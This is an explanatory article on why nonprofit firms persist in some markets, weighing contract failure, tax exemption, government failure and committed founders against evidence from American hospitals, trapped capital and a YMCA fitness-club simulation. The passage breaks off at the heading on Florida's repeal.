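# Why nonprofit firms last in some markets: tax exemption, government failure and committed founders

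## Nonprofit firms and four explanations of where they last

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Economists and lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. In the United States it comes from the state law under which the organisation incorporates, and it binds officers, directors and members. Nonprofits run most American hospitals and nearly all private schools, but they are almost absent from most other industries. Economists have long asked why nonprofits last in some markets and not others, and there are at least four serious answers.

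The constraint allows nonprofits to make a profit. In the 2024 fiscal year, American nonprofit hospitals kept 5.9 percent of their operating revenue after costs, compared with 14.5 percent at for-profit hospitals, according to *Acute inpatient services* (2026), a data book from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people. A nonprofit hospital has to spend that money, now or later, on its mission, while a for-profit hospital can pay it to shareholders.

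Managers can still benefit personally from a nonprofit, through their salaries and through perks bought with some of the surplus. *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) models this algebraically. If a firm makes a profit of π, the owner of a for-profit receives π, while the manager of a nonprofit receives only d(π), the cash value to them of the perks π can buy. d(π) is never more than π, because anyone with the cash could buy the same perks. The constraint therefore reduces the financial incentive but doesn't remove it.

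Nonprofit status does not bring tax exemption automatically, either. The clubs of the American Automobile Association are nonprofits, yet the tax authorities ruled that they must pay income tax, as the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, noted in 1981. (Tax exemption here means relief for the organisation itself, from income, property or sales tax. The charitable deduction goes to the donor, who subtracts a gift from taxable income.)

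### Capital without shares

A share is a claim on future profits, so an organisation that is barred from distributing profits cannot sell shares. Its capital must come from gifts (including government grants), debt, and surplus retained from earlier years.

All of these sources are slow or limited. Gifts depend on finding willing donors. Lenders want repayment on schedule whether or not the venture works, and they usually want someone else's money in the business first to absorb the early losses. An organisation that has not opened yet has no surplus to retain. When demand for a service jumps, nonprofits enter and expand slowly, and for-profits fill the gap. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, thought the lack of share capital was probably one reason for this slow response. Another may be that founders have little to gain personally from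 moving fast.

Outside money can ease the limit. For three decades after the Second World War, the federal government gave nonprofit hospitals and universities large capital subsidies. Any explanation of why those industries look as they do has to take these subsidies into account.

### How large a share, and of what

Nonprofits that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the main category for charities, provided 9.9 percent of private-sector jobs in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit organizations state and regional employment trends*. Health care and social assistance, together with education, accounted for 83 percent of those jobs. The bureau's *Nonprofit Sector Research Data* shows that the distribution of jobs across industries had barely changed since 2007.

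Within health care, the shares vary greatly. The recent figures below come from the hospital data book and two companion volumes from MedPAC, *Post-acute care* (2026) and *Other services* (2026), and the older ones come from Hansmann's 1996 chapter.

| Industry | Year | Measure | Nonprofit share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals on Medicare's standard rates | 2024 | Hospitals | 63% | MedPAC |
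| | 2024 | Inpatient stays | 72% | MedPAC |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 2024 | Facilities | 20% | MedPAC |
| | 2024 | Stays under traditional Medicare | 21% | MedPAC |
| | 2024 | Traditional Medicare payments | 17% | MedPAC |
| Freestanding home health agencies | 2024 | Agencies | 7% | MedPAC |
| | 2024 | 30-day periods of care | 14% | MedPAC |
| Dialysis | 2024 | Facilities | 10%, government included | MedPAC |
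| Day-care centres | 1990 | Places | 56% | Hansmann |
| Primary and secondary schools | 1990 | Enrolment | 10% | Hansmann |

The nonprofit share of a market depends a good deal on how one measures it. Nonprofit home health agencies are few but large, so their share doubles when one counts care instead of agencies. In skilled nursing, the nonprofit share drops when one counts money, partly because nonprofit facilities receive lower payments per day.

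Nonprofits' share of the hospital market depends on how it is counted. MedPAC's own table gives them 43 percent of general hospitals and 69 percent of inpatient stays, but most of that gap comes from the table's method. MedPAC splits ownership only for hospitals on Medicare's standard rates, while the total also includes the small rural hospitals that Medicare pays at cost, which are 30 percent of all hospitals and have about 2 percent of the stays. Without those hospitals in the total, the nonprofit shares are the 63 and 72 percent in the table above. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) puts nonprofits at 58 percent of community hospitals of every size. Hansmann's 1992 figure was 64 percent of beds. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

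The term "hospital" also covers quite different markets. For-profit firms own 84 percent of rehabilitation hospitals and 82 percent of long-term acute care hospitals, according to *Key Facts About Hospitals*, from the health policy research group KFF.

The nonprofit share of a market also depends on whether government providers are counted. In 1990, nonprofit schools had 10 percent of all pupils, public schools had 89 percent and for-profit schools had about 1 percent. Nonprofits therefore had roughly ten of every eleven pupils in private schools. Their share of private pupils is the relevant figure for a theory about what parents do when they leave the public system, while a theory about how many leave requires the share of all pupils.

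### Contract failure, the explanation to beat

Hansmann gave the best-known explanation in 1980, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the *Columbia Law Review*, still ranks it as the leading economic theory. Someone who gives to Oxfam is buying food or medicine for a stranger and has almost no way of checking that the stranger got it. Patients and parents of small children face a milder form of this problem. The economist Maitreesh Ghatak, in a chapter of Powell and Bromley's *The Nonprofit Sector* (2020), reduces the argument to two costs. Good service costs c_h to produce and poor service costs c_l, which is less. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so both sell at one price, and a for-profit owner gains c_h − c_l on every sale by supplying the poor one. A nonprofit manager cannot keep that difference and so has little reason to cheat. The theory is called contract failure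 because the contract cannot protect buyers and donors, so those who understand these incentives prefer the nonprofit.

The account fits charities funded by donations very well. It fits less well where nonprofits sell a service for a fee, which is how the sector earns most of its income. In 1976 sales brought in 70 percent of its revenue and contributions and grants only 15 percent, according to figures from the economist Burton Weisbrod that Hansmann cited. By 1996 Hansmann doubted that fee-charging nonprofits in health, education and care gave noticeably better quality than for-profits at similar prices. If they don't, something else must explain why there are so many of them. Hansmann suggested that they might remain from a time when donations funded such organisations, or that they might depend on public support such as tax exemption.

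### Three rivals

The tax explanation, which builds on the second suggestion, is that nonprofits last because they are exempt from income and property tax. The exemption lets them undercut for-profit competitors, or keep more of their surplus and use it to grow. Hansmann defended it as compensation for their lack of share capital. If this explanation is right, nonprofits should shrink if the exemption ends or if their for-profit competitors' taxes are cut, since the advantage is only as large as the tax those competitors pay.

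Weisbrod proposed the government failure account in 1975. It concerns collective goods, which many people use at once and which are hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Elected governments tend to supply roughly what the typical voter wants, so some people are left wanting more, or something different. They pool their money to provide it through nonprofits. Money from these dissatisfied minorities sustains the nonprofits, and it should shrink as public provision grows.

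The economist Estelle James looked instead at who starts these organisations. Very often the founder is a church or religious order that wants to spread or keep a faith, and a school is a good place to do that. Secular believers can found nonprofits for similar reasons. These ideological entrepreneurs accept less money than an ordinary owner would, so they lose little from the nondistribution constraint. On this account, nonprofits depend on cheap, committed labour and whatever money the movement behind them can raise. They should shrink when fewer people are willing to found and staff them.

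Side by side, and with everything else held still, the simplest version of each account gives these predictions for the nonprofit share of private output:

| Change | Contract failure | Tax exemption | Government failure | Committed founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can check quality | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The state ends the exemption | Little change | Falls | Little change | May fall |
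| The state provides more itself | Little change | Little change | Falls | May rise |
| Fewer believers found organisations | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

The two entries marked "may" in the last column come from a model by Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson, which Malani and colleagues summarise. The model is separate from James's theory but makes a similar assumption, that some owners care about how much they produce as well as about profit. Those owners choose the nonprofit form wherever they can find donations, and they behave like firms with unusually low costs. Donations are scarce, so for-profits serve the remaining demand. Tax breaks lower the nonprofits' costs and raise their share. When public provision expands, it displaces for-profits one for one, because they are the marginal firms.

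That last result is useful because it conflicts with Weisbrod's. If a city opens public clinics and the nonprofit clinics shrink, the evidence favors government failure, but if the for-profit clinics close and the nonprofit ones continue, it favors the founders' account.

### Why the accounts are hard to tell apart

The evidence usually fits more than one of the four explanations. The Catholic Church operates about one in ten American hospitals, according to KFF. Nuns might have founded one of these hospitals in a county whose voters would not pay for a public hospital. If it also pays no property tax and its patients cannot judge the surgery, all four explanations are true of it. Ghatak points out that simple models of this kind each isolate one force and hold the others constant, so a case that departs from a model does not necessarily refute it.

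Religious diversity makes it particularly hard to separate the effects of unmet demand from those of the supply of founders, because it raises both. Suppose a town has large Catholic, Lutheran and Baptist populations. Parents there will disagree about what a school should teach, so a single public system will leave many of them unhappy, and demand for private schools will be high. But the town also has three churches, each with clergy, buildings and a motive to open a school before the others do. Weisbrod and James would therefore both expect more nonprofit schools in diverse towns.

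Causation can also run backwards in the tax account. Hansmann found that the exemption was mostly extended to industries after nonprofits had appeared in them. For-profit companies dominated the performing arts early in the twentieth century; when nonprofit orchestras and theatres multiplied, the tax authorities decided that they counted as "educational". Nursing homes, an industry that hardly existed before the 1930s, became "charitable" even though most of the nonprofit ones charged residents the full cost. The large number of nonprofits in exempt industries is therefore very weak evidence, by itself, that the exemption drew them there. A better test would use tax rates that differ for reasons unconnected with the nonprofits, or an industry where some of them lost the exemption.

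Malani and colleagues found few studies that could distinguish between the formal theories. At the level of a whole industry, the theories they modelled mostly predict the same things. They tentatively favoured altruistic motives, which gives weak support to the founders' account because they reviewed evidence only from health care and left Weisbrod's theory out of the comparison.

### Founding, growth and exit

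Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "last". Why people found nonprofits, why nonprofits grow and why they stay in a market are separate questions, but nonprofits' market share on a given date combines the effects of founding, growth and exit.

Hospices, which care for the dying, show how a market's growth can reduce the nonprofit share. The number of American hospices rose from 4,840 in 2019 to 6,706 in 2024, and for-profits accounted for all of the net increase, though much of it occurred in a few states (MedPAC, 2025). From 2015 to 2024, the number of for-profit hospices doubled while the number of nonprofit ones fell, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026). Even if every nonprofit hospice had stayed open, the nonprofit share would have dropped steeply, because for-profits accounted for the growth.

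A nonprofit can stay in a market even when it is less efficient than its for-profit rival, as Hansmann illustrated with two imaginary hospitals in one town. Each has $100 million in net assets and pays tax at 50 percent, with no exemption for the nonprofit. The for-profit earns $15 million a year and keeps $7.5 million after tax, a 7.5 percent return that its investors could also get elsewhere. The nonprofit is worse run, earning $6 million and keeping $3 million. Investors would want to sell its buildings and put the money somewhere better, but a nonprofit has no investors. Its managers can put the $3 million into new wards, grow by up to 3 percent a year, and in time drive the more efficient hospital out of business.

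A nonprofit could stay at its present size indefinitely even with zero profit after depreciation. Hansmann called such organisations "traps for capital". The law makes it hard to move their assets to another purpose, and administrators seldom choose to shrink them. Outsiders cannot force either change through a takeover, because nonprofits have no shareholders to buy out. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) treats this protection as both a source of stability and a shelter for inefficiency. The nonprofit share of a dying industry can therefore rise because for-profits leave first.

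The trap is not perfect. The number of dialysis facilities under nonprofit or government ownership fell by 6.8 percent in 2024, against 0.8 percent for for-profit ones, by MedPAC's count. (A facility can close or change hands while the organisation that ran it survives, so this is weaker evidence of exit than it looks.)

Hansmann's example also suggests that a tax reform can change how fast a nonprofit grows without forcing it to close. With the exemption, the hospital keeps all $6 million and can double in size in about 12 years if it reinvests everything. Without it, doubling takes about 23 years. The hospital stays open in both cases, so a study that counted only closures would find no effect.

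## American hospitals and the value of tax exemption

American hospitals are a good test of the tax explanation. Nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals treat similar patients, often in the same city, and the exemption saves nonprofits billions of dollars a year. Taxes differ from state to state, so economists can check whether nonprofits have a larger share of the market where for-profit hospitals pay higher taxes. They generally do, but the only effect whose size has been published is small, and taxes do not explain well why nonprofit hospitals stay open when demand falls sharply.

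### What the exemption saves a hospital

Suppose investors in a hospital want a return of r after tax, and the government taxes profit at a rate t. A hospital financed entirely by shares keeps (1 − t) of each dollar of profit, so it has to earn r/(1 − t) before tax. If r is 8 percent and t is 21 percent, the current federal rate, it has to earn 10.1 percent. An exempt hospital that wanted the same 8 percent to reinvest would only have to earn 8 percent. On $100 million of buildings and equipment, the for-profit hospital has to collect about $2.1 million a year more from patients and insurers.

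Property tax widens the gap. If the tax is τ for each dollar of property, and the hospital can deduct it from taxable profit, the for-profit has to earn r/(1 − t) + τ. In their research review, *The Property Tax Exemption for Nonprofits*, Sjoquist and Stoycheva (2008) cite average rates between 1.6 and 2.5 percent. At 2 percent, the for-profit needs to earn 12.1 percent and the exempt hospital 8 percent, so property tax accounts for nearly half of the difference.

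Debt narrows the gap because a for-profit can deduct interest. If each hospital borrows half its capital at 5 percent, the for-profit's average cost of capital before property tax is 7.6 percent and the nonprofit's is 6.5 percent.

Generous depreciation rules also narrow the advantage of tax exemption and can even reverse it. Sjoquist and Stoycheva give a formula for a nonprofit that could either own its building or rent from a taxed landlord. Owning saves τ − δt(α − 1)/(1 − t), where τ is the property tax rate, t is the income tax rate, δ is the rate at which the building actually loses value, and α is the landlord's depreciation allowance as a multiple of that loss. Suppose a building loses 4 percent of its value a year, the allowance is twice that, and the property tax is 2 percent. If the income tax rate is 50 percent, the landlord's tax break is worth 4 percent a year, more than the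 property tax, so renting is cheaper for the nonprofit. At 21 percent, the tax break is worth only about 1.1 percent, so owning is cheaper. When Congress introduced faster depreciation for buildings in the early 1980s, some nonprofits sold theirs to for-profit firms and leased them back.

The income tax exemption is worth nothing to a hospital without taxable profit, because it would owe no income tax anyway. Property tax doesn't depend on profit. At a rate of 2 percent, a hospital with $100 million of property and no exemption would owe $2 million even in a year when it lost money.

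Gentry and Penrod (2000), in *The Tax Benefits of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, estimated the value of nonprofit hospitals' tax benefits in 1995. Exemption from federal and state income tax saved the hospitals $4.6 billion, and exemption from property tax saved $1.7 billion. For the median hospital, the two savings together equaled about 2.5 percent of total assets each year. The income tax saving varied widely with profits, and the property tax saving varied mostly with state and local rules. Access to tax-exempt bonds added $354 million. These estimates assume that hospitals would behave the same way if taxed, which is doubtful.

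The federal part of the saving is now smaller for a given profit, because the federal rate was 35 percent in 1995. MedPAC's figure for 2024 has nonprofit hospitals keeping 5.9 percent of their operating revenue. A 21 percent tax on that surplus would take about $1.24 of every $100 of revenue, where the old rate would have taken $2.07. (State income taxes and property taxes would come on top.)

A nonprofit hospital can spend its tax saving on lower prices or better care, which would attract patients, or on new wards. It can also spend the money on free treatment for the poor or higher salaries, or lose it to slack management, so the saving doesn't automatically attract patients. Sjoquist and Stoycheva could find no study of whether a larger exemption changes what nonprofits provide or their costs.

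### Why the income tax affects growth more than survival

A nonprofit can carry on with no profit at all, so it doesn't need the 8 percent assumed in the comparison with 10.1 percent. Hansmann pointed out in 1981 that a nonprofit making no profit would owe nothing under an income tax. A for-profit that is barely worth keeping open still owes income tax, because its investors' ordinary return counts as profit.

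Taxing for-profits and exempting nonprofits have different effects. The tax raises the price for-profits must charge, which allows less efficient nonprofits to survive. The exemption lets nonprofits keep more of their surplus and grow faster. If Congress cut the corporate tax rate, nonprofits would face cheaper competition, whereas ending their exemption would barely affect those already breaking even.

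(Some economists think the corporate tax falls only on profits above the ordinary return. If they are right, taxing for-profits doesn't raise their prices, and only the effect on nonprofits' growth remains.)

Faster growth matters because nonprofits can't sell shares. Hansmann defends the exemption as compensation for this limit because a retained surplus both pays for new equipment and reassures lenders, who will then lend more. At 1981 rates, an income tax would have taken about half of that surplus.

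The argument justifies exempting only nonprofits that serve buyers better than for-profits would. Otherwise, the government is subsidising the kind of firm that is worse at raising capital. Hansmann doubted that hospitals passed this test. Contract failure did not seem important for most hospital services, and the industry already had too much capital. A Senate committee reported in 1979 that the country had at least 130,000 unneeded hospital beds.

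The exemption should have its largest effect where demand is growing. Suppose nonprofits start with half of a market and pay for all their growth from a surplus equal to 6 percent of their assets. Demand grows by 5 percent a year, and for-profits supply whatever the nonprofits can't. Exempt nonprofits grow by 6 percent a year and have 60 percent of the market after 20 years. If they pay tax at 21 percent, they grow by 4.7 percent and have 48 percent. In a market with flat demand, the tax would mostly delay their expansion, although Hansmann thought it would also lead some managers to stop expanding sooner.

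Growth seems to favour for-profit hospitals. Bruce Steinwald and Duncan Neuhauser found in a 1970 study, cited by Hansmann, that for-profit hospitals gained on nonprofit ones during the 1960s in the states where population was rising fastest. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003), in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, describe a longer cycle before Medicare began in 1966. The ratio of for-profit to nonprofit hospitals rose when demand grew quickly and fell when growth slowed, partly because for-profit hospitals converted to nonprofits. This pattern could reflect a shortage of capital at nonprofits, but it could also mean that their managers were in less of a hurry to expand.

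### Tax rates and hospital beds

If tax exemption explains why nonprofits last, they should have a larger market share where for-profits pay higher taxes. Hansmann tested this in 1987 with 1975 data from the 50 states, covering hospitals, nursing homes, vocational colleges and schools. In *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals*, Gulley and Santerre (1993) followed hospitals in every state over two decades. Sjoquist and Stoycheva review both studies, along with other hospital studies by Mullner and Hadley (1984), Chang and Tuckman (1990) and Hu (2006).

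| Study | Data | Measure | Effect of higher property tax on nonprofit share | Effect of higher state corporate tax on nonprofit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullner and Hadley | Tax changes, 1972–1983 | Change in for-profit share | Not tested | None detectable |
| Hansmann (1987) | 50 states, 1975 | Beds | Positive, not significant | Positive, generally significant across the four industries |
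| Chang and Tuckman | Tennessee counties, 1982–1985 | Patient days | Negative, significant | Not tested |
| Gulley and Santerre | 50 states and Washington, D.C., every five years, 1967–1987 | Beds | Positive, significant | Positive, significant |
| Hu | National series, and states in 1975–2000 | Beds and admissions | Not tested | Positive |

Hansmann's property tax result was weak. The effect had the expected sign in all four industries, but it was statistically significant only for vocational colleges, even at the lenient 10 percent level. When Hansmann used the tax rate in each state's largest city instead of the state average, the effect was not significant in any industry. The study also took account of population growth, and for-profits again had larger shares where the population had grown quickly.

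Hansmann had taken the number of government beds as given. Gulley and Santerre used more data and let the government share respond to taxes too. They estimated separate equations for the nonprofit, for-profit and government shares and required the three shares to add up to one.

They found that a 1 percent rise in the property tax rate was associated with a 0.041 percent rise in the nonprofit share. Sjoquist and Stoycheva call this rather small. If nonprofits have 60 percent of the beds, even doubling the property tax rate would add only about two percentage points to their share. Sjoquist and Stoycheva give no comparable figure for the corporate tax.

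The estimates for the other ownership shares do not entirely fit the tax explanation. Higher corporate taxes went with a clearly smaller for-profit share, as expected. Higher property taxes also went with a smaller for-profit share, but less clearly. Any gain in the nonprofit share must come from other hospitals, so part of the property tax effect may have come at the expense of government hospitals, which don't pay the tax either.

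The evidence is stronger for the corporate tax than for the property tax, which is surprising. Both are taxes on capital, and by Hansmann's 1981 reasoning the property tax exemption should matter more for survival, because firms owe property tax even in bad years. Measurement error may explain the difference. Property tax rates vary from town to town, so a state average is a poor guide to what any one hospital would pay, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Chang and Tuckman avoided this problem by using counties, and found the opposite of what the tax account predicts. But many Tennessee counties had one hospital or none, so a county's nonprofit share is a crude measure.

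Geography is a bigger worry. In 1995, according to Gentry and Penrod, there were no for-profit hospitals in Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island or Vermont, while Texas, Florida and California had nearly half of all for-profit beds. A state might have both high taxes and many nonprofit hospitals because it is old, with charities that built hospitals in the nineteenth century and a population that has grown slowly since. Controlling for recent growth only partly solves this problem. Sjoquist and Stoycheva knew of no study that measured how much of the regional pattern comes from taxes.

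The national record is another rough check. The top federal corporate tax rate fell from 52 percent in 1960 to 35 percent in 2000. For investors who want 8 percent after tax, that lowers the required return before tax from 16.7 to 12.3 percent, a large cut in the for-profits' handicap. Yet *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* (David, 2009) reports that nonprofits had about 70 percent of beds throughout those four decades. For-profits grew from 6 percent of beds in 1971 to 12 percent in 1992, but their gain came from government hospitals' share, while the nonprofit share went from 63 to 64 percent.

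This doesn't prove that taxes are unimportant, since Medicare and much else changed over the same period. Taxes may also have affected the size of hospitals. In 1960 the average nonprofit hospital had more than three times as many beds as the average for-profit one, but by 2000 it had only 32 percent more. David explains this with a model in which all hospitals have the same aims, and each chooses the legal form whose tax treatment suits it best. In that model, a smaller tax advantage for nonprofits makes the two kinds of hospital more alike in size.

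### Glaeser and Shleifer's four objections

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer doubt that taxes are the main reason nonprofits exist. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), they explain, without assuming any tax benefit, why a founder might give up the right to profits, and they offer four facts against the tax explanation.

John Muir founded the Sierra Club, a conservation group, in 1892, before the modern federal income tax. Nonprofit hospitals are even older. Pennsylvania Hospital dates from 1752, and the country had 178 hospitals by 1873. So the income tax exemption can't have created the nonprofit hospital, but the property tax exemption, which goes back to colonial times, might have helped.

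Most donors, they add, get little tax benefit from giving. In 1994, 55 percent of contributors had household incomes below $40,000. But households with incomes above $100,000 gave half of the money, and a charity's budget depends on the amount given rather than the number of donors. Their argument is also about the charitable deduction, which matters little to hospitals. Gentry and Penrod estimate that hospital donors saved $1.1 billion in tax in 1994, compared with the $6.3 billion that hospitals saved in income and property tax in 1995.

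Glaeser and Shleifer also note that many nonprofits exist even though they can't receive tax-deductible gifts. These include civic leagues, trade associations and social clubs, but most of them are still exempt from income tax. Automobile clubs have to pay income tax, so they show that a nonprofit can last without the exemption, at least when its members want the service enough to pay for it.

Their last fact is that volunteers supply nearly 40 percent of nonprofits' labour, although nobody can deduct the value of donated time. The lack of a deduction doesn't put volunteering at a disadvantage, because the tax system treats gifts of time and money alike. Someone who works an extra hour for $40, gives the $40 to charity and deducts it owes no tax on that hour, and neither does someone who volunteers for the hour and earns nothing. The fact is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it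 is still a good sign that many people help nonprofits for reasons other than tax.

Glaeser and Shleifer are probably right that nonprofits would exist without tax advantages, but their facts are much less useful for estimating how large the nonprofit share would be. The Sierra Club is older than the income tax, and people volunteer without a tax benefit. Both facts would still hold if ending every exemption cut the nonprofit share of hospital beds from 70 percent to 30.

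### Trapped capital

Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days patients spent in nonfederal American short-stay hospitals fell by 45 percent, while the number of beds in those hospitals fell by only 25 percent. Hansmann and colleagues suspected that nonprofit ownership explained much of the lag.

A half-empty nonprofit hospital traps capital in the way Hansmann describes, because no owner can withdraw the assets and no buyer can force it to close wards. Its managers can run it at a loss for a time by drawing on reserves. They may sincerely believe that their duty is to provide as much hospital care as possible, and the doctors who practise there will usually agree, since their incomes depend on the hospital.

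Hansmann and colleagues expected religious hospitals to behave differently from secular nonprofits. A church doesn't legally own its hospitals, but it often controls them and has other uses for their money. Governments are in a similar position with public hospitals.

They tested this on 12,753 urban zip codes between 1985 and 1994. They divided each hospital's beds among the surrounding zip codes, assigning more to nearer ones, and used the number of elderly people on Medicare as a proxy for demand. They then compared zip codes within the same metropolitan area to remove the influence of factors that affected the whole area equally. They estimated the responses to rising and falling demand separately.

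| Ownership | Estimated fall in beds when the elderly population falls by 10% | Actual change in beds, 1985–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 1.5% | −21.4% |
| Government | 1.1% | −29.6% |
| Religious nonprofit | 1.1% | −32.5% |
| Secular nonprofit | 0.4% | −20.0% |

Secular nonprofits responded to falling demand less than a third as strongly as for-profits. When demand rose, the differences were smaller and all the responses were weak, as expected in an industry with too many beds. Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues (2006), in *Does the Profit Motive Make Jack Nimble?*, use a model that also predicts faster entry and exit by for-profit hospitals.

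The actual changes in the last column differ less, since secular nonprofits and for-profits shrank by almost the same amount. Hansmann and colleagues say this is because nonprofits were more common in areas that started with unusually many beds, so they had more to cut.

Even among for-profit hospitals, a 10 percent fall in the elderly population reduced beds by only 1.5 percent, so local population loss can't explain much of the industry's 24 percent cut. New medical techniques and pressure from insurers shortened hospital stays everywhere, and comparing neighbouring zip codes can't show how each kind of owner responded to the shorter stays.

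Trapped capital therefore helps explain why nonprofits kept their share of beds, but it probably didn't raise that share much over these nine years. Secular and religious nonprofits together had 75.6 percent of the beds in the sample in 1985 and 76.1 percent in 1994. Secular nonprofits' share of all beds in the sample rose from 54 to 57 percent, while religious nonprofits' share fell from 21 to 19 percent.

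Some of that shift came from hospitals that changed ownership. Of the 65 religious hospitals that did so, 56 became secular nonprofits, as did 47 public hospitals. Capital could also leave the secular nonprofit sector. Thirty-seven secular nonprofits became for-profit, while 22 for-profit hospitals became secular nonprofits.

Comparing religious and secular hospitals is especially useful for judging the tax explanation. Both are nonprofits and can claim the same exemptions, yet the religious ones responded more than twice as strongly to falling demand. Taxes can't easily explain that gap, but whether someone can move the hospital's money elsewhere explains it quite well.

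It is less clear whether slow exit is harmful. Beds are expensive to build, so closing a ward too quickly may be a mistake. But Kessler and McClellan had earlier found that elderly heart attack patients in areas with many beds per patient cost Medicare more and died more often.

Hansmann and colleagues suggested that governments could make nonprofits leave the market sooner by withdrawing tax exemption from hospitals that give little free care. Hansmann's 1981 argument implies that the choice of tax matters a great deal. An income tax would not push out a hospital that breaks even, because it would have no profit to tax. A property tax would reduce the hospital's reserves every year until it raised more money, cut its costs or closed. But even a property tax may have little effect. *Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not* (2020) found that ending the property tax exemption for nonprofit assisted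 living facilities in Florida had almost no effect on their operations.

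## Fitness clubs, assisted living and Blue Cross without tax exemption

Comparing states with different tax rates tests the tax explanation only indirectly, because none of the exempt nonprofits in those studies had to pay the tax. Cases where nonprofits lose the exemption are more informative. Economists have simulated this loss for American fitness clubs, while nonprofit assisted living facilities in Florida and the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers actually lost the exemption. In the simulation, far fewer nonprofits open. The Florida facilities carried on almost exactly as before, and the insurers stayed nonprofit for years before some became for-profit companies.

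### Why taxing rivals may not help a nonprofit

Harrison and Seim (2018) study fitness clubs in *Nonprofit tax exemptions, for-profit competition, and spillovers to community services*. They begin by criticising earlier work that compared places with different tax rates. A higher tax doesn't change an exempt nonprofit's costs, so it can help the nonprofit only by hurting its rivals. The tax has to keep some for-profits out of the market, and their customers have to accept the nonprofit as a substitute. If those customers don't, the place ends up with fewer firms.

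Fitness clubs are a good industry for studying why nonprofits last because governments run very few of them. Nonprofits had about 20 percent of American club members in 2007, and nearly all nonprofit clubs belong to the YMCA. Harrison and Seim chose 629 towns and small cities that were far enough from other large places to count as separate markets. These markets had 2,117 for-profit gyms, and 266 of the markets had a YMCA with a fitness centre.

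In their model, a for-profit gym opens if it expects at least to break even. Its payoff in a given town is

Π = Xβ + g(N) + γY − (Zδ + ηT + ε)

Here X describes local demand (population and income, for example), N is the number of for-profit gyms, and Y is 1 if the town has a YMCA and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the local cost of land, T is the property tax bill, and ε is everything not in the data. The YMCA's payoff has a similar form but without T. It can also include the value the YMCA puts on serving more people, although this can't be separated from ordinary demand in the data.

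The town is in equilibrium when every gym there at least breaks even, one more gym would lose money, and the YMCA is present only if its own payoff is positive. Harrison and Seim couldn't observe profits, so they looked for the parameter values (β, γ, η and others) that best explained which clubs each town had.

Harrison and Seim estimated the average property tax bill for gyms in each town because nobody publishes it. They took the average bill per business in each state and adjusted it by the ratio of the local tax rate to the state average. The result was about $6,700 a year, close to the $6,563 average of the few actual bills they found.

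Higher property taxes did keep for-profit gyms away, but YMCAs and gyms hardly competed. If every YMCA disappeared, the average number of for-profit gyms per town would rise only from 2.77 to 2.85. Both kinds of club preferred richer towns, but YMCAs were more common where fewer people had degrees and more people lived alone. (The model treats all commercial gyms as alike. Seim told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the YMCA might compete more with some chains than with others.)

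In 2013 the Kansas legislature considered exempting commercial gyms from tax. Harrison and Seim simulated a full property tax exemption for these gyms and found that the number of commercial gyms would rise by 16 percent, while the number of YMCAs would fall by less than 3 percent. The YMCA share of all fitness centres would drop from 13.2 to 11.7 percent, mostly because there would be more commercial gyms. Taxing commercial gyms therefore raises the nonprofit share but adds few nonprofits.

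This matters for the hospital studies, which measured shares of beds. The nonprofit share can rise with the tax rate even if nonprofits gain almost no customers. Hospitals may be closer substitutes for each other than a YMCA and a commercial gym are, so the problem could be smaller for hospitals. But Harrison and Seim cite a similar result from Ballou's 2008 study of nursing homes. For-profit homes were more likely to enter where there was no nonprofit home, but nonprofits were no more likely to enter where there was no for-profit.

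### Taxing the YMCA

To simulate the loss of the exemption, Harrison and Seim reduced the YMCA's payoff in each town by the average local property tax bill, multiplied by the effect they had estimated for gyms. YMCA entry fell by 26 percent. For-profit gyms increased by less than 1 percent, so they did not replace the missing YMCAs.

This was a simulation, and none of the YMCAs in the data had lost an exemption. The 26 percent seems to be an average of the percentage falls in individual towns. The predicted number of YMCAs per town falls 21 percent, from 0.420 to 0.332.

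Many YMCAs also run day-care centres or after-school programmes. In a second version of the model, the YMCA could open a gym alone or a gym with youth services. Without the exemption, entry with youth services fell by about 20 percent, or roughly 32 after-school programmes across the 629 towns. The government could spend the new tax revenue on replacing them, but one YMCA's tax bill would cover only about 4 percent of the cost of a typical programme.

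Harrison and Seim write in the abstract of the published version of their paper that YMCAs with a youth programme account for most of the lost entry. In the 2018 estimates, this is because most YMCAs have such a programme; those without one declined by a slightly larger percentage.

The size of the main effect is doubtful. The model doesn't measure payoffs in dollars, and the simulation assumes that a given tax bill would discourage a YMCA as much as a commercial gym. But 83 percent of the gyms had annual sales below $500,000, while the most common size for a YMCA was 50 to 99 employees. A bill of about $7,000 would be a minor expense for an organisation that large. YMCAs have bigger buildings, and the few assessments that Harrison and Seim found imply bills perhaps four or five times as high, but even those are well below the cost of one or two full-time staff. Harrison and Seim also ran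 a milder simulation, in which the tax takes the same proportion of a YMCA's payoff as of a gym's. Entry then fell by 10 percent, which is easier to believe.

Entry here means being present in a town. Harrison and Seim observed the market at one point in time, and the median YMCA had been in business directories since at least 1984. The simulation is therefore best read as a prediction of how many towns would have a YMCA in the long run. It doesn't predict that a quarter of existing YMCAs would close after a repeal.

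### Florida's accidental repeal

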